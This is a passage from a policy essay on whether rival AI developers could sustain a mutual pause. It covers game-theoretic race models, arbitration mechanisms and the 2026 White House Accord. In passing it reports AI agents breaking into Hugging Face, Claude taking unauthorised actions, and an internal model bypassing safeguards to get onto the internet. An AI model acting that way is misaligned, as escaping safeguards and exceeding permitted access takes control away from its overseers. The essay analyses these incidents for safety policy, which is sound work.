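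A competitor would be unwise to rely now on OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had set out five principles in April, and Euronews (2026) pointed out that stepping aside was not among them. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That is closer to joint deferral, but he did not specify what would trigger such a period or how long it would last. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five principles guided its work.

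### What developers have offered since June 2026

Developers have offered to slow down several times since then, usually on condition that others do too. In a June essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was a prediction, and it depended on a means of verification that did not yet exist.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also endorsed the statement, according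 to Fortune (2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. Some had doubts even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

The pauses that followed were unilateral, and each company was responding to its own incidents. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an internal test, and in August the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said that month that it would not have to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Claude had also taken unauthorised actions, and Anthropic later disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments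 for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace frontier development. Three of his main competitors endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

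None of the developers promised the others a particular speed, trigger or length of delay. The White House Accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September did not limit speed either. The most concrete result of the essay was a commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and premises. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. Evaluators could help to verify a deferral once developers had agreed to one.

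Amodei also said that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responds to this kind of worry about China. It argues that a domestic slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and steal.

### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve its safeguards and no incident had prompted the delay. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

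UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such a delay could achieve during a takeoff. If all three labs slowed their research enough to arrive six weeks later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%. If only one lab did, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 74%, and that lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to 31%.

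Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had told investors in its October securities filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic has no obligation to any competitor to keep the delay and can end it whenever it likes.

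Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman disclosed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". An internal model had bypassed safeguards to get onto the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Altman and Brockman complained that they often made such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, and asked for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind.

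Amodei's other proposal would affect the capability lead more directly. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. In the earlier example, a better model let developer A work 50% faster, and its lead grew from six months to a year. If A had to wait three months before using the model, its lead would grow to only ten and a half months. The wait would apply again to each new model, so the protection would not end on a single date. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would shorten the lead in the example by about a week.

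### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed if it is ahead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it has such an argument or is no longer ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

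Neither company policy gives competitors a right to enforce it. The policies could also weaken each other, since one developer's decision to release with fewer safeguards can give another a reason to do the same. Anthropic's rule calls for a leader to use its lead for safety, which should reassure a developer that is falling behind. But the required delay may be short if the leading companies are only a few months apart, and Anthropic has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

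## Would a mutual stop hold without an enforcer?

No competitor can enforce any of these promises, but that might not matter if each developer preferred to stop whenever its rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and work out when two rival firms would stop without such an agreement.

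In the model, both firms improve their technology at the same constant speed, and each chooses when to stop. A firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and each keeps earning from what it has built. A firm that stops alone therefore loses ground to its rival and still faces the risk of disaster. If both stop, neither expects its position to get worse, so neither has a reason for preventive action.

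### Competition or coordination?

In the simplest version of the model, five rates determine what the firms do.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | How fast a firm discounts future profits | 0.1 |
| λ | How often disaster strikes while either firm is developing | 1 |
| α | How fast a firm's own progress raises its profits | 0.5 |
| β | How fast its rival's progress lowers them | 0.25 |
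| ω | How fast a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Varies |

All of these are rates per unit of model time, which Fudenberg and Koh do not tie to months or years. If the unit were a year, λ = 1 would mean a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing.

If one firm has already stopped, the other's future profits grow at rate α while it continues, but it risks losing all of them at rate λ. It will therefore stop only if λ is greater than α, which is 0.5 here. When both firms are developing, each one's profits grow at only α − β, or 0.25, because each firm's progress hurts the other.

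If λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, both firms would be better off stopping together, but each would carry on if the other stopped. This is a competition problem, and an unenforced agreement would fail. If λ is above 0.5, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does, so they face a coordination problem. If λ is below 0.25, both prefer the race to a mutual stop. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar range at very low risk, provided that the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

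Developers would coordinate on stopping only if the danger were very high. If the unit of time is a year and progress raises a developer's profits at a rate of 0.5, a developer whose rival had stopped would stop too only if the chance of disaster exceeded 39% a year. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If the people in charge thought a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing the company's future profits, a chance of about 5% a year would be enough to make them stop.

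### If each firm can see the other

In the general version of the model, the danger can grow as the technology advances, so the firms may face a competition problem at first and a coordination problem later. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a ceiling in any equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing alone). The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. It is finite as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further.

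The proof works backwards from the case where one firm has already stopped at the ceiling. The other firm's rival is no longer advancing, so by definition that firm wants to stop too. If both firms reach the ceiling while still developing, either can stop first without losing ground, because it knows the other will see this and stop immediately. Neither firm therefore has a reason to continue. The same reasoning works for more than two firms.

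Even if a mutual stop at the ceiling holds, it may come too late to prevent disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their technology, they stop after 1 unit, and the chance that disaster has struck by then is 22%. If a firm that is one unit ahead would take 73% of the market, they stop only after about 3.5 units, and the chance rises to 78%.

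### When news of a stop arrives late

In practice, a developer might need months to be confident that a rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random detection lag averaging 1/ω. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground because its rival is still improving.

The next table uses the example rates with λ = 1, so both firms would like to stop immediately. Each entry gives the value of an outcome to one firm as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time.

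| Outcome | ω = 1/15 (average lag 15) | ω = 0.43 (average lag 2.3) | ω = 1.79 (average lag 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| This firm stops now, and its rival stops on learning of it | 1.18 | 2.98 | 6.02 |
| The rival stops now, and this firm stops on learning of it | 2.50 | 5.15 | 7.91 |
| This firm stops now, and its rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

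A joint stop is worth 10 to each firm because it then earns 1 per unit of time forever, discounted at 0.1. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85, or about 1.18, because the profits probably won't last long.

Stopping first is worth more than racing forever only if news travels faster than a critical rate:

rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

If detection is slower than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm does no better by stopping first if it expects its rival to race until it learns of the stop. Stopping together is also an equilibrium. Even an unenforceable agreement on a date could therefore be useful, because both firms would know which equilibrium to expect.

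If detection is faster than the critical rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first. At a rate of 0.43, for example, stopping second is worth 5.15 and stopping first only 2.98, so both may hold out for a while. This delay can't last long when detection is fast. At a rate of 10, stopping second is worth only about 0.6 more than stopping first, while each firm loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both keep racing. Holding out for a tenth of a unit, the average lag at that rate, would use up the advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average lag.

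An average lag of 15 units is far too long for safety, because disaster strikes after one unit on average. If one firm stopped immediately at the critical detection rate, there would be a 94% chance of disaster before its rival found out. Stopping first is still worth considering at that rate only because racing is so bad and a joint stop is so good. At a detection rate of 10, the chance of disaster before the rival found out would be 9%.

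Whether stopping first is worthwhile also depends on how patient the firms are. If they discounted the future twice as fast, it would be worthwhile only up to an average lag of 7.5 units, instead of 15. A developer that needs to impress investors this year is therefore harder to coordinate with than one that plans for decades.

### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped, its rival would stop too on learning of it. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a kind that never stops, whatever it learns. They call this kind "crazy", but a sane firm would behave the same way if it thought λ was 0.4 instead of 1. Its rival would therefore have to worry about honest disagreement over the danger as well as recklessness.

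Trust here means the odds that the rival is willing to stop. Odds of 0.09, for example, are a probability of about 8%. A firm that stops when its rival never does gets a payoff of 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. It should take this risk only if the odds are at least 0.44 divided by its gain from stopping when the rival is willing.

A firm's gain from stopping depends on how the firms try to stop. If they have agreed on a date, a firm can stop then or race on until it learns that its rival has stopped. With a rival that is willing to stop and a detection rate of 0.43, stopping on the date is worth 10 and waiting is worth 5.15, so the firm gains 4.85 by stopping and needs odds of 0.09. If there is no agreed date and one firm has to go first, that firm gains only 2.98 − 1.18 = 1.80 and needs odds of 0.24.

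This creates three zones of trust at a detection rate of 0.43:

- If each firm thinks there is less than an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, both race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 8% and 19%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 19%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race until it heard of a stop. Two willing firms might still both hold out forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. It is at most 6% if each thinks the other as likely as not to be willing.

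Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreement to stop on a set date more tempting, because a firm that waits for proof doesn't have to wait long. At odds of 0.09, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once the detection rate rises above about 0.43, while stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79. Between those rates, both firms race until disaster strikes. Cutting the average lag from 2.5 units to 1 would therefore undermine an agreement to stop together, and stopping first would become worthwhile only if the lag fell below about 0.56.

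This surprising result applies only to firms that trust each other very little. With the example rates, such a gap exists only if each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at between about 7% and 12%. If trust is higher, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. And if the firms were right to put the chance at 8%, at least one would be unwilling in more than 99% of cases, so disaster would almost always follow anyway. The result matters mainly for willing firms that badly underestimate each other's willingness, or for impatient firms. If r were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the range would run from about 22% to 36%.

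At the other extreme, if each firm thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is below about 5%, neither will stop, however quickly monitoring would detect a violation.

### What the model takes for granted

Unlike real developers, both firms in the model know how large the danger is and agree about it. A developer that thinks the danger is small will keep going even if it sees every rival stop, without breaking a promise or misreading anyone. Evidence about the danger could therefore do more for a mutual stop than faster detection, if it convinced the most sceptical developer.

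The danger in the main model also vanishes once development ends. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that stays at its level when the last firm stopped. A firm then gains nothing by stopping unless going further would make the danger worse. When the danger grows exponentially with the technology, there is a finite ceiling only if the danger grows proportionally faster than a firm's own progress raises its profits. Some dangers from AI would probably last after a stop, since criminals could keep misusing existing models. This makes a mutual stop harder to sustain than the main results suggest.

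Perhaps the model's most important limit is that the two firms are identical and start level. Neither is in decline until one of them stops, so the model leaves out the pressure that a follower feels from the beginning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this pressure is real. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

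*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models unequal players who compete through an activity that threatens them all once it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity even if they value winning differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. If that carries over to AI developers, an agreement among the cautious ones would achieve little unless the least cautious developer also joined.

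### Why some race models are more pessimistic

The best-known earlier model of an AI race does not allow for a mutual stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams that each choose a level of safety once. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. How much teams mind losing is called "enmity", which is the same for every team but varies between scenarios. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

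The next table shows the chances of disaster under their formulas when capability varies twice as much between teams as safety can.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, knowing more about capabilities never makes the race safer. This seems to contradict the usual case for transparency, but Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about one another's strength, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* can respond after learning whether a rival has stopped. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' static model couldn't act on that information because it has already made its only choice.

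*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge of developers' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory very likely. Otherwise, public knowledge helps on balance, because developers may discover that the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile.

Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold also comes from a model of one-time choices. Gan acknowledges that labs might behave differently if they could observe one another's leads and adjust. But even firms that choose only once can respond to a competitor's restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In a large enough market, these firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to make them worse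 off. However, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm could convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

Whether a mutual stop needs an enforcer therefore depends largely on whether developers can observe and respond to each other in time. Developers do respond to one another over weeks and months, so the static models are probably too pessimistic about a stop holding without an enforcer. They are more realistic about a final sprint that would be over before anyone could react.

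### If firms can start again

*Racing to Ruin* describes a permanent stop. Developers have discussed only temporary ones, and a developer that can restart may do so in secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, therefore let each firm change speed, pause or resume at any moment. In their model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a racing firm. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, so two firms that both move at the pace of safety research face no danger.

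Without an enforcer, the threat of a renewed race can hold the agreement together. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as it sees the other do the same, and races if it doesn't. This works only if the danger of racing is large enough. Suppose that the firms discount profits at 10% a year, safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, a year of racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5, and a year of racing by its rival lowers them at a rate of 0.45. Suppose also that the danger is constant whenever capabilities are beyond the safe level. The firms then can't sustain the safe pace if the danger is below 2.5% a year, but above that they can if each sees the other's progress immediately.

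This is far less than the 39% a year that a permanent stop would need with the same α. The firms give up less because they keep improving at half speed.

But a developer may keep its best models internal for months before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed period during which each firm's progress is hidden. This period also delays the profits and dangers of a new model. A firm can advance secretly during this period and keep the lead it has built even if its rival then starts racing. The faster AI progresses, the larger that lead will be. Their formula gives the longest hidden period at which the safe pace can still hold, using the illustrative numbers above.

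| Danger while capabilities are beyond the safe level | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | None |
| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any length |

If the danger were 3% a year, the agreement would not work if a developer kept its best model internal for six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten this hidden period by reporting on internal progress. An evaluator might not see enough, but if it worked, it would help most when the danger was moderate. At 2% a year, even perfect information would not make these two firms slow down.

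The firms can also start at different levels in this model. If safety research is close behind the leader, the leader may slow down or pause while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep to the safe pace. That would ease the pressure on a declining developer, because its rival would be giving up the lead. But if safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing to preserve its advantage, despite the danger to itself.

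## What could an arbitrator decide, and why would developers obey?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a developer may learn late that its rival has stopped, but the models leave out the arguments real developers would have about what they have learned. Suppose Alder and Birch, from the earlier deferral example, have both stopped training, and Birch then starts a large job on its new chips. Birch calls it exempt safety research, but Alder thinks it is the next model. If nobody can settle the question, Alder has to trust Birch or restart its own training.

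An arbitrator could settle it. Developers could give one any of four jobs, which need different evidence and different remedies.

| Job | Question in the example | Evidence needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing facts | Did a model pass the test that starts the deferral? Who is ahead? | The same tests, run on each developer's best internal models | A finding, either published or given privately as a yes or no |
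| Ruling on breach | Was Birch's job exempt? | Chip records, code, staff testimony and an agreed definition of exempt work | Damages, deletion or sharing of the new model, or Alder's release from its own promise |
| Ordering interim restraint | Should Birch's job stop until the ruling? | Signs of a breach, and of harm that money could not repair later | A temporary stop |
| Dividing benefits | How much does Birch owe Alder under a promised floor? | Accounts, and an agreed formula | Money, chips or access to a model |

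### Establishing the facts

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died. Britain and Russia came close to war but agreed instead to a commission of inquiry, a procedure created by the Hague Convention of 1899. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard witnesses in Paris. In February 1905 they reported that no torpedo boats had been present and, by a majority, that the Russian admiral was responsible for the firing. They added that their findings did not discredit his ability or his humanity. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

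The commission could not order Russia to pay anything. It succeeded because both governments wanted a way out of the dispute, and the report gave them one that Russia could accept without much humiliation. The inquiry also barely delayed Russia's fleet, which left a few officers behind to testify and sailed on towards Japan. A developer that had to stop training for four months while arbitrators heard witnesses would be much less willing to take part.

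The closest AI equivalent is the investigation that followed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members of the non-profit METR and a researcher from another non-profit carried it out at OpenAI's invitation and published their findings in August. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Analysis of this quality may be good enough for a public report, but a developer facing a large penalty would contest every error.

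An arbitrator would also need a rule that protects staff who answer its questions. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. The rule would be needed whether or not those dismissals were justified.

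Establishing which developer is ahead is harder than establishing what happened in the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, because the developers can change the evidence. Each has reason to make its model look weak if a test result triggers a pause, and strong if followers have promised to yield to the leader. An arbitrator would therefore need to run the tests itself, or at least choose them after the developers had submitted their models.

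### Standing still during an investigation

In 1913 and 1914, William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, signed treaties with about thirty countries. Under each treaty, if diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, a five-member commission would investigate, usually within a year, and neither side could start a war until the commission reported. Each side could then do as it liked, whatever the report found. Bryan hoped a year would be long enough for tempers to cool.

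He had also wanted to stop the parties from arming in the meantime. A few of the early treaties, with Central American states, barred both sides from expanding their military programmes during an investigation. A state that felt threatened by a third power could still expand, but it had to tell its treaty partner confidentially, and the partner could then do the same. Most of the other treaties, including those with Britain and France, did not limit arming.

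A ban on fighting does little for a declining power if both sides can keep arming during the investigation, because the shift in power that it fears continues. The equivalent for AI developers would be a promise not to sue, lobby against or obstruct each other while an arbitrator deliberated, even as they continued training. That would protect the rising developer and harm the declining one. The Central American clause is a better model. American developers would probably insist on an exception for Chinese progress, and under a similar clause, any developer that used the exception would also release the others from their obligations.

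Delay can also favour one side even if both stand still. At the Hague conference of 1899, the German delegate Count Münster told his American counterpart, Andrew White, that Germany could mobilise in ten days and that arbitration would only give its rivals time to get ready. Germany never signed a Bryan treaty. A developer whose main strength is speed could object to arbitration for the same reason.

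### Emergency orders and the response window

Companies can get faster decisions than states could in 1914. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a party that cannot wait for a full tribunal can apply for an emergency arbitrator. The Chamber normally appoints one within two days, and the arbitrator then has 15 days to make an order, which the full tribunal can later change.

Such orders can work between technology companies. In 2013 Yahoo paused the move of its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system, though its contract with Microsoft required the move. An emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to continue, and a federal court in New York confirmed the order within weeks of Microsoft's application.

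How much this speed matters depends on the response window, the time a rival has to respond between detecting a secret advance and that advance becoming decisive. Suppose Birch's secret training run would give it a decisive lead after six months. If Alder takes two months to detect the run, the response window is four months. If the ruling takes another three months, one month is left for a remedy.

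Birch could carry out an order to delete the model or hand over a copy within that month. Releasing Alder from its own promise would not help much, since Alder would have one month to match five months of work. If Birch obeys an order to stop, the remaining month does not run out, so the time limit matters mainly if Birch ignores the ruling and others have to force it to comply.

The table assumes that Birch's advantage grows steadily and that it obeys the first order it receives.

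| Procedure | When Birch stops | Share of a decisive lead it has by then |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling only | Month 5 | 83% |
| Emergency order 17 days after detection | Month 2.6 | 43% |
| Automatic stop as soon as Alder complains | Month 2 | 33% |
| Detection takes four months; final ruling only | Too late | 100% |
| Detection takes four months; emergency order | Month 4.6 | 76% |

Three months is not especially slow for a ruling. METR (2026) reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report came out. Anthropic was cooperating and had already written down what METR was reviewing. A developer accused of cheating would presumably be less helpful.

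An emergency arbitrator has to decide before knowing whether the complaint is true. In the example, Birch would lose about two and a half months of legitimate research if it were wrongly ordered to stop, and would gain the same amount of extra secret progress if it were wrongly allowed to continue. If a month of secret progress does four times as much harm as a month of lost research, the arbitrator should order a stop whenever it thinks the chance of a breach is above 20%, which means many innocent developers would have to stop.

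A declining developer could exploit this by making weak complaints to slow its rival down. A complaint can have a large effect before anyone has tested it thoroughly, as the warning that led to the worldwide shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed. The agreement could require the accuser to put down a deposit, which it would lose if the complaint was baseless, or to suspend its own similar work until the ruling.

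### Dividing the benefits

Arbitrators routinely decide how to divide money. In American baseball, for example, a player and a club that disagree about salary each propose a figure, and a panel must choose one. An extreme proposal will probably lose, so both sides have reason to be moderate. Alder and Birch could use the same method to decide what Birch owes under a floor.

The parties can even ask an arbitrator to set compensation without deciding who was to blame. The United States and Chile did this in the only well-known use of a Bryan commission, more than seventy years after the treaties. They asked it to set compensation for the 1976 murder in Washington of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister. In 1992 the commission set the amount at about $2.6 million, which Chile paid without admitting liability.

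A floor on the benefits of advanced AI would be much harder to administer, because Birch might earn its profits in a form the formula didn't cover.

### Why would the loser obey?

The most obvious reason to obey an arbitrator is that courts can enforce the award. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign arbitral awards. They can refuse on a few grounds, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy, but they can't decide the case again. The Federal Arbitration Act sets similar rules for awards between two American companies. Enforcement of emergency orders is less certain, because countries differ on whether a temporary order counts as an award. Singapore and Hong Kong have passed laws to make these orders enforceable.

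The developers can also leave deposits with the arbitrator, which they lose if they ignore a ruling. Suppose Birch would gain $10 billion by ignoring a ruling and thinks there is an even chance that a court would make it pay $8 billion. Its expected loss in court is $4 billion, so it will obey only if it also stands to lose a deposit of more than $6 billion. The deposit needed therefore grows with the value of cheating, and for a decisive lead it could be more than any developer could afford.

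A ruling can matter even if nobody enforces it, because the other developers can use it to decide when to act. If the agreement releases them as soon as the arbitrator finds that Birch has breached it, Birch faces a renewed race. Without an arbitrator, Alder might restart the race over a misunderstanding, or hesitate because it was unsure whether the others would agree that Birch had cheated.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a third party that cannot enforce its decisions can sometimes do as well as one that can. In the model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A contest destroys part of the prize.

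Suppose a contest destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong developer beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two equally strong developers have even chances. Each developer is as likely to be strong as weak. A strong developer then expects 0.64 of the prize from a contest with a weak rival and 0.40 from one with a strong rival, or 0.52 on average, so it will reject a rule that always splits the prize evenly. But if the rule gives more to strong developers, weak ones will claim to be strong. To discourage them, the third party has to let some pairs that both claim strength go to a contest.

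An arbitrator with full powers does best by giving a strong developer about 0.60 against a weak one and leaving two strong developers to a contest 57% of the time. The overall chance of a contest is then 14%.

A mediator can only recommend. If it always proposed 0.60 for a strong developer facing a weak one, the strong developer would realise that its rival was weak and hold out for the 0.64 it could expect from a contest. So the mediator hears each side in confidence and varies its advice. When a strong developer faces a weak one, the mediator recommends 0.64 for the strong one about 69% of the time and an even split otherwise. When both are strong, it either recommends an even split or leaves them to fight. A strong developer offered half therefore can't tell which kind of rival it has, and accepting is as good for it as fighting. A strong developer still gets 0.60 on average against a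 weak rival, and the chance of a contest is still 14%. If both developers instead declared their strength openly and honestly, the lowest chance of a contest they could achieve would be 21%.

The mediator has to keep secrets and be willing to walk away from some disputes, which would be difficult for a public body meant to prevent disasters. The result also concerns strength that is hidden today, so it does not solve the commitment problem. A mediator without force could help Alder and Birch agree on a division now, but a floor that falls due later would still need enforcement.

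### Arming before the hearing

Making disputes less destructive can encourage developers to prepare for them. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli, Ramsay and Squintani, 2019) studies this effect in a model where each side first decides in secret whether to arm. Direct peace talks make war less likely for any given level of arms, but they also encourage so much arming that war becomes more likely overall. Suitably designed mediation avoids this because it settles disputes while keeping arming to a minimum.

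The earlier numbers show part of the reason. If the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, being strong rather than weak is worth about 0.10 to a developer when both sides declare their strength openly, but only 0.07 with the confidential mediator. A developer that had to give up 0.08 to become strong would therefore do so before open talks but not before mediation.

If an arbitrator divided benefits according to each AI developer's strength on the day of the hearing, developers would race to train stronger models before then, which would be their equivalent of arming. A safer division would use their strength on a date before the dispute began, or a formula that gives little weight to strength.

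### The White House Accord

None of the arrangements that developers have made or discussed so far amounts to arbitration between them. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 comes with the most political backing. It is a two-page voluntary document in which each company promises four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

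- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The audit could produce facts that a later arbitrator would need. But the auditor does not compare the company with its rivals, and it reports to the company's own board. The Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard notes, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about very similar models.

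President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories could let such a committee hear complaints between them, but nothing in the Accord gives it that power.

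On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Each company can do all of this alone. The Accord's promise of regular meetings on shared standards is more relevant to arbitration, because an arbitrator can't rule on a trigger that every developer defines differently.

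### The proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a body that could write such definitions. The idea came from a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed that an organisation funded by industry and overseen by government test advanced models before release, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

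The companies now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The working group has not decided what enforcement powers the body would have, whether it should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

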